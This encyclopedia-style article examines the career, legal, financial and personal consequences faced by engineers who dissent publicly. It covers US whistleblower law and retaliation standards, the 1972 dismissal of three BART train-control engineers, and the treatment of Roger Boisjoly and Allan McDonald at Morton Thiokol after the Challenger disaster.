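# Career and personal consequences for scientists and engineers who dissent publicly

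## What public dissent is and what it can cost

Public dissent means openly contradicting a current or former employer, outside the organisation's own channels, on a matter of safety, honesty or the public interest. Scientists and engineers are well placed to do it, since they often run the tests and see the results before anyone else, but they also depend for their income on the job that gave them this knowledge. American cases go back at least to 1972, when San Francisco's BART rail system dismissed three engineers, and the most recent concern researchers at AI companies in 2026. Some of these people lost work, money, friendships and health, while others kept their careers or built new ones.

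The more familiar word is whistleblower, which means a present or former member of an organisation who discloses what they believe to be wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. This meaning derives from a 1985 definition by the scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers". *The Sound of Silence* (2016), from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes the 1985 definition as perhaps the most widely used. Whistleblowing and public dissent only partly overlap. A technician who quietly phones an inspector is a whistleblower but not a public dissenter. An engineer who writes a newspaper column against her company's view of a well-known risk is dissenting publicly, but she may have nothing to disclose.

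Myron and Penina Glazer wrote about employees who refuse to go along with what they see as wrongdoing and then expose it, and preferred to call them "ethical resisters." The term is narrower than "whistleblower," which also covers people who never refused to go along.

### From the memo to the newspaper

Most dissent starts as an internal objection, such as a memo to a manager or a refusal to sign a test report. This can bring punishment even though it is not yet public dissent. A report to a regulator takes the matter outside the organization, often without making the reporter's name public. Public testimony before a legislature, a court or an inquiry puts the witness's name on record, though a witness under subpoena may have had little choice about appearing. A leak passes information to a journalist or another outsider, usually anonymously, so it becomes open dissent only if the leaker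 comes forward or the employer identifies them. In a public resignation, the employee leaves and says why. The employer can no longer dismiss them, but it may still be able to enforce contracts they signed.

People seldom do only one of these. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, surveyed 92 whistleblowers whose jobs had changed or ended after they spoke up. Nine in ten had raised their concern more than twice, and nearly as many had taken it to more than one recipient. They tended to approach the press only when other options had run out. An engineer whose manager ignores a memo, for example, might write to the regulator, which might then open an inquiry and need the engineer as a witness.

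Sometimes a person becomes a public dissenter without deciding to, because the details of a complaint can identify who made it even if nobody leaks the name. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the US Labor Department agency that investigates many retaliation complaints. Its manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, made by the only lathe operator.

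### Punishment, and the contracts that threaten it

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they dissented, ranging from exclusion and bad reviews to dismissal and lawsuits. The legal term for the harm is adverse action. OSHA considers an action adverse if it could dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up, so its effect on onlookers matters as much as its effect on the target. This test also covers subtle harms. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* lists mockery, isolation, false accusations of poor performance and exclusion from important meetings alongside firing and demotion. It also lists constructive discharge, in which the employer makes working conditions so bad that the employee quits.

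Coworkers also ostracise whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, and may do so with or without the knowledge of senior managers. One explanation in its review of the research is that whistleblowing can bring fairness into conflict with loyalty, so coworkers who are thinking about loyalty see a colleague betraying the group rather than righting a wrong.

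Blacklisting occurs when other employers in the same industry refuse to hire a known dissenter. OSHA uses the word more narrowly, for an employer that deliberately interferes with someone's chances of getting another job, for instance by disparaging them to a company that is considering hiring them. A dissenter may therefore be refused work throughout the industry without being able to show that anyone interfered.

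Contracts can also restrict what employees say publicly. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose the employer's information, and it often lasts after the job ends. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer. An engineer who tells a reporter that the company's managers are careless about safety may break a non-disparagement agreement without revealing anything confidential. Companies can make employees choose between signing and risking their vested equity, meaning shares or share rights they have already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher faced that choice in 2024, with nearly $2 million at risk.

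### The ledger

It helps to record the harms to each person under the same seven headings: job, income and assets, later career, legal exposure, standing among colleagues and neighbours, family, and health. Most of these appear in the study by Kenny and colleagues, which is useful as a list of what can go wrong. It is much less useful for judging how often things go wrong, since the researchers sought out people whose jobs had changed or ended because they spoke up, and found many of them through advocacy groups. Broader studies are better suited to estimating frequency.

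Some dissenters are dismissed, and others resign under pressure. Others stay on for years with fewer duties and no prospect of promotion, though outsiders may think their careers are unharmed. Financial losses can include pay, part of a pension, savings spent during unemployment, any equity given up and the cost of retraining. Many whistleblowers also spend hundreds or thousands of unpaid hours learning the law and assembling evidence for their own cases, when they might have been looking for work.

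Later career is a separate entry because someone who loses a job may find another and still be shut out of their profession. A reactor safety specialist who cannot work for any reactor company has lost most of the value of her training, even if she soon finds a job teaching school physics.

A dissenter who is dismissed may sue and have to pay lawyers, and the employer may sue the dissenter for breaking a contract. Among the 40 people who gave Kenny and colleagues a figure, legal costs ranged from under £1,000 to over £1 million.

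The remaining consequences are harder to measure in money. Colleagues stop calling. In a town that depends on one employer, neighbours may blame the dissenter for putting their jobs at risk. Marriages come under strain, sometimes because a confidentiality agreement prevents the dissenter from telling their spouse what is going on. People report depression, anxiety and high blood pressure. These problems also worsen one another, because illness makes it harder to find work and lack of work makes it harder to pay for treatment.

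Public dissent can also bring benefits, though they are fewer than the costs. Most people in the same survey reported peace of mind, and many had made new friends or felt that they had helped others. About one in six reported a positive career change. Dissent can also lead to awards and to new work, such as teaching, consulting or advocacy. Some dissenters are vindicated when an inquiry, a court or an accident shows that they were right, but this can take years and does not restore a salary. A settlement may bring money without vindication, and some interviewees were disappointed that theirs included neither an admission nor an apology.

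Self-respect and a lost pension can't be measured in the same unit, and two people with identical losses can reasonably disagree about whether speaking out was worth it. Adding up each person's gains and losses into a single total would therefore be falsely precise.

### Employment at will

How much a dissenter stands to lose depends partly on what the employer may lawfully do, which in the United States is a great deal. Under the default rule, employment at will, either side can end the relationship at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, dates the rule to the second half of the nineteenth century, when courts treated employer and employee as equals in bargaining and so let employers dismiss workers as freely as workers could quit.

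Most other countries require a cause for dismissal, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). In the United States, only Montana requires one by general statute, after a probationary period. In other states a contract can require cause, but companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff and union agreements cover only the workers the union represents, so a typical research engineer has neither.

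Judges have made several exceptions to at-will employment. The most important for dissenters is the public-policy exception, which forbids dismissals that violate an established policy of the state. It began in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a union official. His union told him to lie to a legislative committee and fired him the day after he told the truth. Muhl counted 43 states with some version of the exception as of October 2000.

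States differ on this exception. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court protected a man who said his employer had fired him for giving the police information about a coworker, although no statute required or permitted him to do so. Two years later Wisconsin's highest court limited protection to firings that violate a policy evident in existing law, and said that praiseworthy conduct was not enough. New York's highest court refused to create the exception and left the matter to legislators. An engineer who warns of a danger that no law yet forbids would have little protection under the Wisconsin approach and uncertain protection even under the Illinois one.

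Statutes fill some of the gaps, each for a particular industry or hazard. OSHA enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of 25 of them. The Energy Reorganization Act covers engineers at nuclear plants, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers analysts who report fraud at listed companies. Others cover railways, pipelines, food, asbestos and clean air. Employees generally don't have to be right about the violation if their belief in it was reasonable, but they do have to find the correct statute and meet its deadline. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* gives the time limit for each law. The general workplace-safety law allows only 30 days from the adverse action, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2019). That is little time for someone who has just lost a job and may never have heard of the law.

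*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that whistleblowers are usually protected only if they raise a covered topic and follow an established reporting procedure. An engineer may therefore be protected when making a true statement to a regulator but not when making the same statement to a newspaper. However, OSHA's manual treats talking to the media about an unsafe workplace as protected in some circumstances. Many laws cover only reports of legal violations, and private-sector employees generally have weaker protection than public ones.

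Congress is considering additions to the patchwork of whistleblower protections. In October 2026, the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Proposals specific to AI are also before Congress.

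### Proving the reason for a dismissal

Even when a statute applies, the employee must show that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that they suffered an adverse action, and that the protected act caused the adverse action. Causation is usually the hardest of these to prove.

An engineer who has missed two deadlines might report an unsafe valve to a federal regulator, only for her company to dismiss her three weeks later for poor performance. Either the missed deadlines or the report could explain the dismissal. A manager is unlikely to have written down that the report was the reason, so she has to rely on circumstantial evidence. OSHA's investigators look at how soon the punishment followed the report, whether managers were hostile to it, whether they treated comparable employees better, and whether the company's explanation has changed.

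All of these clues can mislead. A dismissal three weeks after a report might be a response to a second missed deadline. A manager may resent the report but have been planning the dismissal for months. Comparing the person's treatment with that of colleagues works well when a whole shift does the same job under the same rules, but badly in a specialised research group where nobody else holds a similar post. The employer also has most of the emails that might show why the person was dismissed.

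Retaliation is also harder to prove when the dissent itself breaks a rule. If an engineer copied confidential files to support her report, the company can admit that the disclosure and the dismissal are connected but still deny retaliation by saying it fired her for taking the files.

How strong a link a dismissed employee must prove between her report and her dismissal varies by statute. Under the general workplace-safety law, she must show that the company would have kept her if she had not made the report. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and several other statutes, she only has to show that her disclosure was a "contributing factor". The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This second standard is much more favorable to employees, and it exists because an employer's intent is so hard to see from outside.

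Even so, it can take a very long time to apply. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, lost his job in 2012 after complaining that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. He won at trial. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning hostility towards him for speaking up. UBS had warned that innocent employers would then be liable for legitimate decisions. The Court answered that an employer can still avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same to an identical employee who had stayed silent.

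A year later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), threw out the verdict on another ground. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The appeals court reasoned that, under this wording, a company might lose merely because it consulted a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower, even if the whistleblowing played no part in the decision. It held that the disclosure must actually have helped cause the dismissal. On 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. This left Murray without a verdict more than thirteen years after he lost his job. OSHA's manual uses the looser wording, and several other appeals courts have used it too, so the test may depend on where the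 employee sues.

Outside a courtroom, there is often no test of whether a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal; she denies the discrimination. Almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues see that as a warning to everyone still inside the company. The timing fits her account, but it would also fit if the company had received a genuine complaint about her that month.

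## Three engineers dismissed by San Francisco's BART rail system, 1972

In March 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART) dismissed three engineers and refused to give them written reasons. All three had warned their managers about the equipment that would drive BART's trains automatically, one of them for almost three years. Seven months after the dismissals, a train with a faulty speed control ran off the end of the track. The case became a standard example in engineering ethics courses, partly because professional societies had to decide what they owed members who got into trouble for following the societies' codes of ethics.

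### The train control and the memos

BART was a public body that the California legislature had created in 1957 to build a commuter railway around San Francisco Bay. Its trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under Automatic Train Control, a network of devices on the trains, beside the tracks and in a central computer that set each train's speed, stops and distance from the next train. A consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel, designed the railway and supervised the contractors; BART's own engineers did not direct this work. Westinghouse won the train control contract in 1967. Roberts's *BART History*, which combines a local reporter's work with BART's publicity material, puts the winning bid at $26.1 million, $3 million below the next bid. The law required BART to take the lowest.

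Holger Hjortsvang had been a systems engineer in BART's maintenance section since 1966. He spent ten months working with the Westinghouse group responsible for the train control, and came to doubt that it would succeed. Much of his objection was about organization. BART had no systems engineering group to oversee the control equipment, and he thought the consortium was not set up to do it either. He wrote five memos to his superiors, the first in April 1969. In one, he predicted that once the full railway was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

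Max Blankenzee, a young programmer analyst, began working with Hjortsvang in 1971 and also wrote critical memos. He got vague spoken replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer, monitored construction in a different department. He thought BART and the consortium were unprofessional in how they supervised the installation and testing of equipment, and that BART's publicly announced opening dates were obviously unrealistic. His managers didn't act on his complaints either. Because Bruder reached his conclusions through separate work, it is less likely that the whole dispute began as one man's grievance.

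Most of this account comes from Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, which first appeared in an engineering newsletter in September 1973. Unger worked from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and newspaper articles, and did not interview the participants. He wrote to three BART managers, but only one replied, and that manager declined to explain anything because of pending legal action. The record of what happened inside BART therefore reflects the engineers' side more than management's.

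### Over the managers' heads

In November 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors, and gave him written material. Helix consulted two other directors, circulated a report to the whole board and top management, and then told the press about the controversy. At a public board meeting in late February 1972, a consulting engineer named Edward Burfine presented the criticisms, and the consortium and Westinghouse defended their work. Unger could not establish whether Helix, the engineers or both had engaged Burfine. The board backed management by ten votes to two, or eight to two according to one of Unger's sources.

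Nobody had yet named the three engineers in public. BART's managers began investigating who had gone to Helix, and the engineers falsely denied prompting his intervention. On 2 or 3 March (accounts differ by a day), BART told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them immediately.

BART never published its reasons for the dismissals or explained them to outsiders, and it ignored the engineers' requests for a hearing or a written statement of the charges. The only recorded reason comes from Hjortsvang, one of the dismissed engineers. He told Gordon Friedlander, who covered BART for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that the general manager, B. R. Stokes, had accused all three of disloyalty. Hjortsvang answered that they had gone to Helix in a final attempt to get management's attention, when they believed the completion of the railway was under threat. He said he had thought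 then that the worst that could happen to their proposals was that Helix would make them public.

The engineers could say that going to Helix was not disloyal, because managers answered to the board on which he sat. They could also say that they had stayed within BART's own channels and that Helix had made the matter public. Unger found it hard to see an approach to the board as irresponsible. He also reports that Bruder had politely turned away a newspaper reporter some months before the dismissals. On this view, the three became public dissenters only because Helix talked to the press and management then tracked them down.

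Management also had a case, though BART did not make it openly. The engineers had gone behind their managers' backs to a single director, may have helped bring in an outsider to argue against BART's contractors, and had then lied about it. (Contact with outsiders was also at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026.) An employer can reasonably object when its engineers lie to it. But by Hjortsvang's account, Stokes accused them of disloyalty, not lying, and they lied only after years in which their memos had achieved nothing. Unger, who plainly sympathized with the engineers, describes *Divided Loyalties* (1980), a book on the case by Anderson, Perrucci, Schendel and Trachtman, as mainly presenting management's point of view.

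### The Fremont accident and the inquiries

BART opened its first line on 11 September 1972, almost three years late. On 2 October a two-car train entered Fremont station, at the end of that line, too fast to stop. One car went through a sand barrier beyond the platform and stopped on a dirt slope. According to Unger's later encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, an electrical fault had corrupted a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed down. Unger blames a short circuit in a transistor, while Friedlander, in *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, and Roberts blame a crystal in the control circuitry. Unger wrote in 1973 that several passengers were hurt, and Roberts wrote that a few were bruised, but BART's own chronology lists no injuries.

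Unger exaggerates slightly when he calls the accident a decisive confirmation of the engineers' concerns. None of the three is on record as predicting this fault, and Hjortsvang's best-known forecast was that trains would stop too often, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The accident did show that a train control system BART had judged fit for passengers could fail dangerously.

The inquiries are better evidence because they examined how BART had run the project, which was most of what the engineers had complained about. A. A. Post's report to the state legislature in November 1972 identified several instances of mismanagement and concluded that the system was not completely safe. A study by the research organization Battelle found that train detection could become unsafe if several circuits failed at once. The state senate appointed a panel of three distinguished engineers, which reported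 in January 1973 that the engineering of the train control was substandard. One of the three, Bernard Oliver, wrote to a Westinghouse vice president that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people".

The National Transportation Safety Board also studied the derailment. Its *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* recommended abandoning the fail-safe concept, the idea that a train should go into a safe state, such as a standstill, when any part breaks. The agency wanted an organized, disciplined approach to the safety of the whole system. Hjortsvang had asked for something close to this when he complained that BART had no group to oversee its systems engineering.

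BART modified its equipment in line with the state panel's analysis. In December 1973 it directed Westinghouse to install a second train-detection system as a backup, although Westinghouse maintained that the railway did not need one. In November 1974 BART sued Westinghouse, the consortium and other suppliers for more than $200 million, alleging faulty design and manufacture. At the time, it was still defending itself against the three engineers, whom it had dismissed after they criticized the same equipment. It had become awkward for BART to suggest that the engineers had had nothing to complain about, although its two positions were not strictly inconsistent, since BART blamed its contractors while the engineers had also blamed BART's supervision.

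### Out of work

The engineers were right, but they did not get their jobs back. *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* estimates that they needed between one and two years to get their careers back on track. They may not have been without pay for all of that time, because they could have taken lesser jobs while trying to return to their old line of work. Unger gives no separate figures for the three men. He calls the experience a painful ordeal that affected their personal lives as well as their careers, but does not say how it affected their homes or health. He names financial hardship as one reason they later settled their lawsuit.

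Blankenzee charged that BART officials had intervened several times to discourage companies from hiring him, calling him a "troublemaker", the same word he had heard when he wrote his memos. If he was right, this was blacklisting even by OSHA's narrow definition. Unger later wrote of "indications" that BART's management had hindered all three men in finding new jobs, but no court ever tested the charge.

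About a year after the dismissals, the three engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. They could make the constitutional claim because BART was a public body. An engineer dismissed by a private company would generally have had only the contract claim.

### What the professional societies did

On 23 February 1972, just before the public board meeting, Bruder telephoned William Jones, the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), and asked for the society's support. Jones had members of Bruder's local chapter look into the matter, and they confirmed the engineers' main claims. After the dismissals, Jones tried to reach Stokes but never got through. BART's chief engineer did speak to him, and expressed surprise at the society's interest.

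CSPE acted quickly and effectively on public safety. In June 1972 it sent the state senate a report on BART, which Post's report acknowledges as its starting point. It did much less for the three men. Neither the local chapter's petition for an investigation of BART nor Post's report mentioned them. CSPE took tentative steps towards a court action on their behalf, then dropped it.

In November 1972 some CSPE officers, including Jones, accused the local chapter of unethical behaviour, citing a rule in the society's ethics code against criticizing other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but CSPE withdrew from the case around the end of the year. Unger attributes this to apparent pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms. Such disputes are inherently difficult for a society of this kind because the dissenter, the managers and the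 contractors may all be members, and many more members work for the contractors.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was slower to act. Hjortsvang was a senior member, but the institute did nothing about the case until its committee on the social implications of technology published Unger's article, a year and a half after the dismissals. In March 1974 the committee called on IEEE's directors to intervene for the three engineers and to set up a permanent way to support others in the same position. In response, the directors commissioned an amicus curiae brief, a court submission by someone who is not a party to the case, and IEEE filed it in January 1975.

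The brief argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied term, unwritten but binding on both sides, that obliges the engineer to protect public safety. An employer who dismissed an engineer for a good-faith effort to meet that obligation would therefore be breaking the contract. This was a clever way around employment at will, and it did not require the engineer to find a statute that covered the hazard. The brief took no position on what had happened at BART.

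No court ruled on the argument in this case. Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of what the engineers had sued for. Divided equally, that came to $25,000 each before legal fees. The engineers were short of money and unsure of winning, and they accepted. Unger adds that their false denials had weakened their case. Even a jury that accepted all of IEEE's brief might have decided that BART dismissed them for lying.

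The brief may have helped produce the offer, but BART's leadership had also changed. Stokes had resigned in June 1974, and in December a newly elected board had replaced the appointed one, so the people who settled the case had less reason to defend the dismissals than those who had carried them out.

Because the case was settled, it could not set a legal precedent for engineers, though lawyers have used the brief's ideas in later cases. California law and BART's own policy now protect people who report improper activity by BART's employees or contractors, even from subtle retaliation such as exclusion from team emails, according to the BART Office of the Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection*. It is less clear whether a memo predicting unreliable trains would count as a report of improper activity.

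IEEE acted on the other half of its committee's request in 1978, when it began letting members appeal to it for help if their careers were in jeopardy because they had followed its ethical principles. It later opened the procedure to non-members working in its fields. Also in 1978, its committee gave Hjortsvang, Bruder and Blankenzee its first award for outstanding service in the public interest. Each received a certificate and $750. Looking back, the three men felt they could not have justified acting any other way.

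## Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald after the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued that it was too cold to launch. Two of them, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, later told a presidential commission how the company had overruled its engineers, and Thiokol sidelined both. Boisjoly left within six months, ill, and became a lecturer and forensic engineer. McDonald became a vice president and stayed until 2001. Comparing the two can help explain why one dissenter fares better than another, because they gave similar testimony about the same decision at the same company. The BART case does not allow this comparison because all three engineers were dismissed.

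### The O-rings and the teleconference

Each booster consisted of stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. During ignition, which took 0.6 seconds, the pressure bent the joint and opened a small gap, so the rings had to spring outward quickly to keep it sealed. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100 degrees Fahrenheit stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. A ring at 75 degrees lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50 degrees had not regained it after ten minutes.

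Boisjoly, a seal specialist, had inspected the boosters from a January 1985 launch, the coldest so far at 53 degrees, and found blackened grease between the rings. In a 31 July memo, which AmericaSpace quotes at length, he warned Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint failed. Lund announced a task force three weeks later, but by October Boisjoly was complaining that even NASA could see the obstacles the task force faced.

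The forecast low for the night before the Challenger launch was 18 degrees. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's data were not clear-cut. Hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees, though the damage in the cold was far worse. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that Thiokol's executives then put NASA on hold and heard their engineers object again, after which Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, polled the managers. When Lund hesitated, Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted to launch.

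NASA's managers asked for further comments before the call ended, and none of the engineers in Utah spoke up. Boisjoly later told the commission that management had the right to decide once it had heard its engineers. McDonald was at the launch site in Florida as Thiokol's senior representative, and he kept arguing with the NASA officials there. The Salt Lake Tribune's obituary of McDonald (2021) reported that he declined to sign the written approval NASA had requested from the company. His own testimony, in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), differs slightly. He said that Mulloy never asked him to sign, but that he told Mulloy he wouldn't. Joe Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed.

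### Testimony and reassignment

The commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, at first heard little about the engineers' objections. At a closed hearing on 10 February, Mulloy testified that everyone had concluded the cold was not a problem. McDonald, sitting at the back, stood up and said that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. The commission's executive director later called this the turning point of the inquiry.

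Boisjoly described the following months in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, and he is the only source for much of that account. He wrote that before a second closed hearing on 14 February, company lawyers advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, ignored the advice. About five days later, Boisjoly gave a commissioner a packet of his memos, which upset the company's lawyer. Around the same time, he wept as he described the teleconference to a reporter from NPR, the American public radio network. Bob Ebeling, a manager who had also opposed the launch, spoke to another NPR reporter. Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to talk publicly and both men feared for their jobs, so NPR withheld their names. On 25 February, Boisjoly testified in public and contradicted his general manager's claim that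 the engineers had been divided.

McDonald was the first to lose his duties. After the hearing on 14 February, Thiokol took away his staff and assigned him to scheduling, for a while under a man who had once worked for him. A new general manager, Ed Dorsey, later made him director of special projects. Thiokol would not let him return to the failure investigation at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and he had to borrow colleagues' copies of reports that nobody sent him. Mulloy came to see him in March. According to McDonald, Mulloy slammed the door and demanded to know why McDonald was giving the commission information without going through Thiokol management and NASA. Mulloy said he had not been upset and had wanted to know why McDonald claimed to have kept protesting after the launch decision, which Mulloy said was untrue.

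Boisjoly's treatment was less obvious than McDonald's. Thiokol sent him home to Utah after the public hearing and gave him the title of seal coordinator for the joint redesign. From mid-March, however, other people presented his work to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. It took him about a month to be sure of this. He wrote that Ed Garrison, the head of Thiokol's aerospace business, had secretly ordered his isolation, and he suspected that the company had given him the title so it could say he was still working on the problem.

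Boisjoly is the only source for the secret order and the motive, but Thiokol's chief executive, Charles Locke, confirmed the isolation. He said that because these employees were testifying and "being somewhat critical of NASA", the company had thought it best for everyone to remove them from daily contact with the agency. Locke thus acknowledged that their dissent led to their removal, a causal link that most dissenters struggle to prove.

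Thiokol did not dispute the reassignments but denied that it had meant to punish anyone. It argued that friction with NASA would harm the work ahead, and that it was reorganizing anyway. Several hundred people had changed duties, including Kilminster, who had signed the launch approval. Thiokol had good reason to avoid quarrels with its customer, but it did so by keeping one of its seal experts at a distance from the seal redesign. Locke told a House committee in June that the company had not been sensitive enough to how the moves would look. He also apologized for remarks to the press, including a complaint about engineers travelling the country at company expense to appear before commissions.

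### The hearing of 2 May

The dispute became public through the commission's last hearing. Boisjoly said that Garrison scolded him the evening before for airing the company's dirty laundry, but also told the engineers to keep telling the truth. At the hearing, Rogers asked the witnesses whether their jobs had changed. McDonald said that he had not been demoted: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job". Boisjoly thought it distinctly possible that the company was retaliating against him. Ebeling had lost control of the seal task force and suspected that testifying had something to do with it. Dorsey had told him that he was overworked while another manager had nothing to do, an explanation Ebeling said had seemed logical at the time.

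Kilminster said he knew of no demotion. Rogers told him that punishing McDonald for telling the truth would be "shocking", and asked him to pass that on to management. The commission then released the testimony, and Congress and the press heavily criticized Thiokol.

This made things worse for the two men inside the company. Boisjoly recalled that at a private meeting on 16 May, Locke said Thiokol had been doing fine until the two men testified about their reassignments, and made it sound as if they were on probation. Many colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and some thought the testimony was damaging the company. These colleagues were already under strain. Ebeling had told the commission that the disaster had brought the other manager's program "to its knees", and a local newspaper had printed a photograph of graffiti on a railway bridge that called Thiokol's people murderers. In towns that depended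 on the plant, people could easily have seen two more critics as a threat to everyone's job.

Boisjoly testified to the House committee in mid-June and found the preparation and the hearings almost unbearable. About a month later he took time off on an executive's advice, realized he could not face going back, and told the company. Thiokol put him on extended sick leave from 21 July 1986 until 18 January 1987, when he qualified for two years of disability pay at 60% of his salary. The Salt Lake Tribune lists his leave among the company's punishments. Boisjoly said he decided not to return, though he blamed the company for making the place intolerable.

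### Lawsuits and lectures

In *Accountability*, Boisjoly wrote that he had sued Thiokol for a billion dollars and NASA for ten million. He also sued Thiokol under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep part of what they recover. He wanted to be compensated for his lost salary and ruined career, and to warn other executives. He complained that everyone involved in the launch decision at Thiokol and at Marshall had changed jobs or retired without penalty.

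In *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988), Judge Winder dismissed both suits against Thiokol before trial, except for two racketeering claims that the parties agreed to drop without a ruling. He held that the laws Boisjoly relied on gave him no remedy even if the company had mistreated him, and did not decide whether it had.

Boisjoly's central claim was that Thiokol had retaliated against him as a witness. Federal law made that a crime, but Winder held that it did not give the witness a right to sue for damages. Boisjoly also claimed that the company had deliberately caused him emotional distress. Utah law required conduct so extreme that it would outrage an ordinary person. Winder wrote that discrediting an employee, threatening his job and removing him from an important position was "certainly not desirable behavior", but not outrageous enough to meet that standard.

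The defamation claim failed because Boisjoly mostly alleged a general campaign to portray him as a malcontent, without quoting what anyone had said. His one specific example was a spokesman's remark that he was "impatient" and had tried to use subcontractors in breach of government contracts, which the judge did not think damaging enough. Boisjoly also alleged a conspiracy between NASA and Thiokol, but most of the harms he listed, such as the astronauts' deaths and the waste of public money, had happened to other people. An antitrust claim failed because antitrust law was not meant to protect against his kind of injury.

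The engineers' openness with NASA before the launch helped to defeat the False Claims Act suit, because a fraudulent claim has to deceive the government. NASA had known about the trouble with the joints for years, partly because Thiokol had reported it. The approval of the launch could not count as fraud either, since NASA had heard the engineers' objections and pressed for approval anyway.

None of Boisjoly's claims relied on a whistleblower statute, and Thiokol had not dismissed him. Locke's statement about why the company had moved its witnesses was therefore of little use in court. Winder considered only whether the statement defamed Boisjoly, and found that it did not. Each side paid its own costs. The decision did not address the claim against NASA.

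By then Boisjoly had started a second career. He spoke about the disaster at MIT in January 1987, and in 1988 he received the American Association for the Advancement of Science's award for scientific freedom and responsibility, according to the Online Ethics Center. He spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on engineering ethics. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73* presents this work as a consequence of blacklisting, citing his 2003 statement to the newspaper that NASA tried to keep him out of the industry. The allegation is his alone, and his health would also have kept him from his old work for at least part of that time. He sometimes chopped wood in the Utah winter to work off his anger. He had been married for 49 years when he died in January 2012.

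People asked Boisjoly whether he would testify again if he knew in advance what it would do to him, his family and his career. He wrote in *Closing Remarks* (1987) that his answer was "always an immediate yes", because he could not have respected himself if he had let the personal consequences guide him. At the time, he was living on disability pay and had not yet lost in court. He was also urging other engineers to act as he had, which gave him some reason to sound certain, but he already knew most of the consequences for him.

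### McDonald's return

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, responded to the reassignments with a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The resolution cited the punishment of McDonald and any other Thiokol engineers who had spoken freely, according to Michigan Public (2021). Thiokol, which had an $800 million contract up for renewal that year, backed down.

Sources disagree about the job Thiokol gave McDonald. Michigan Public and The Salt Lake Tribune report that the company made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. Boisjoly called McDonald's restoration superficial. He wrote that McDonald only got his old job back, that people who had stayed silent received promotions, and that those who had refused to face the flaws in the old joint were directing the design of the new one.

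The timing may explain most of the disagreement. In June 1986 McDonald was still a director, heading a task force that Locke said would lead the redesign. UBC Press' *Allan J McDonald*, an author biography, says he was "later" vice president of engineering for space operations during the redesign. Boisjoly stopped working in July 1986, so he could have been right that McDonald was not promoted at first and have missed the later promotion. He was better placed to judge the early design choices. By his account, he was the only person at Thiokol who reviewed a Texas company's proposal for an alternative seal. He got the company a hearing, but management had already chosen the main design.

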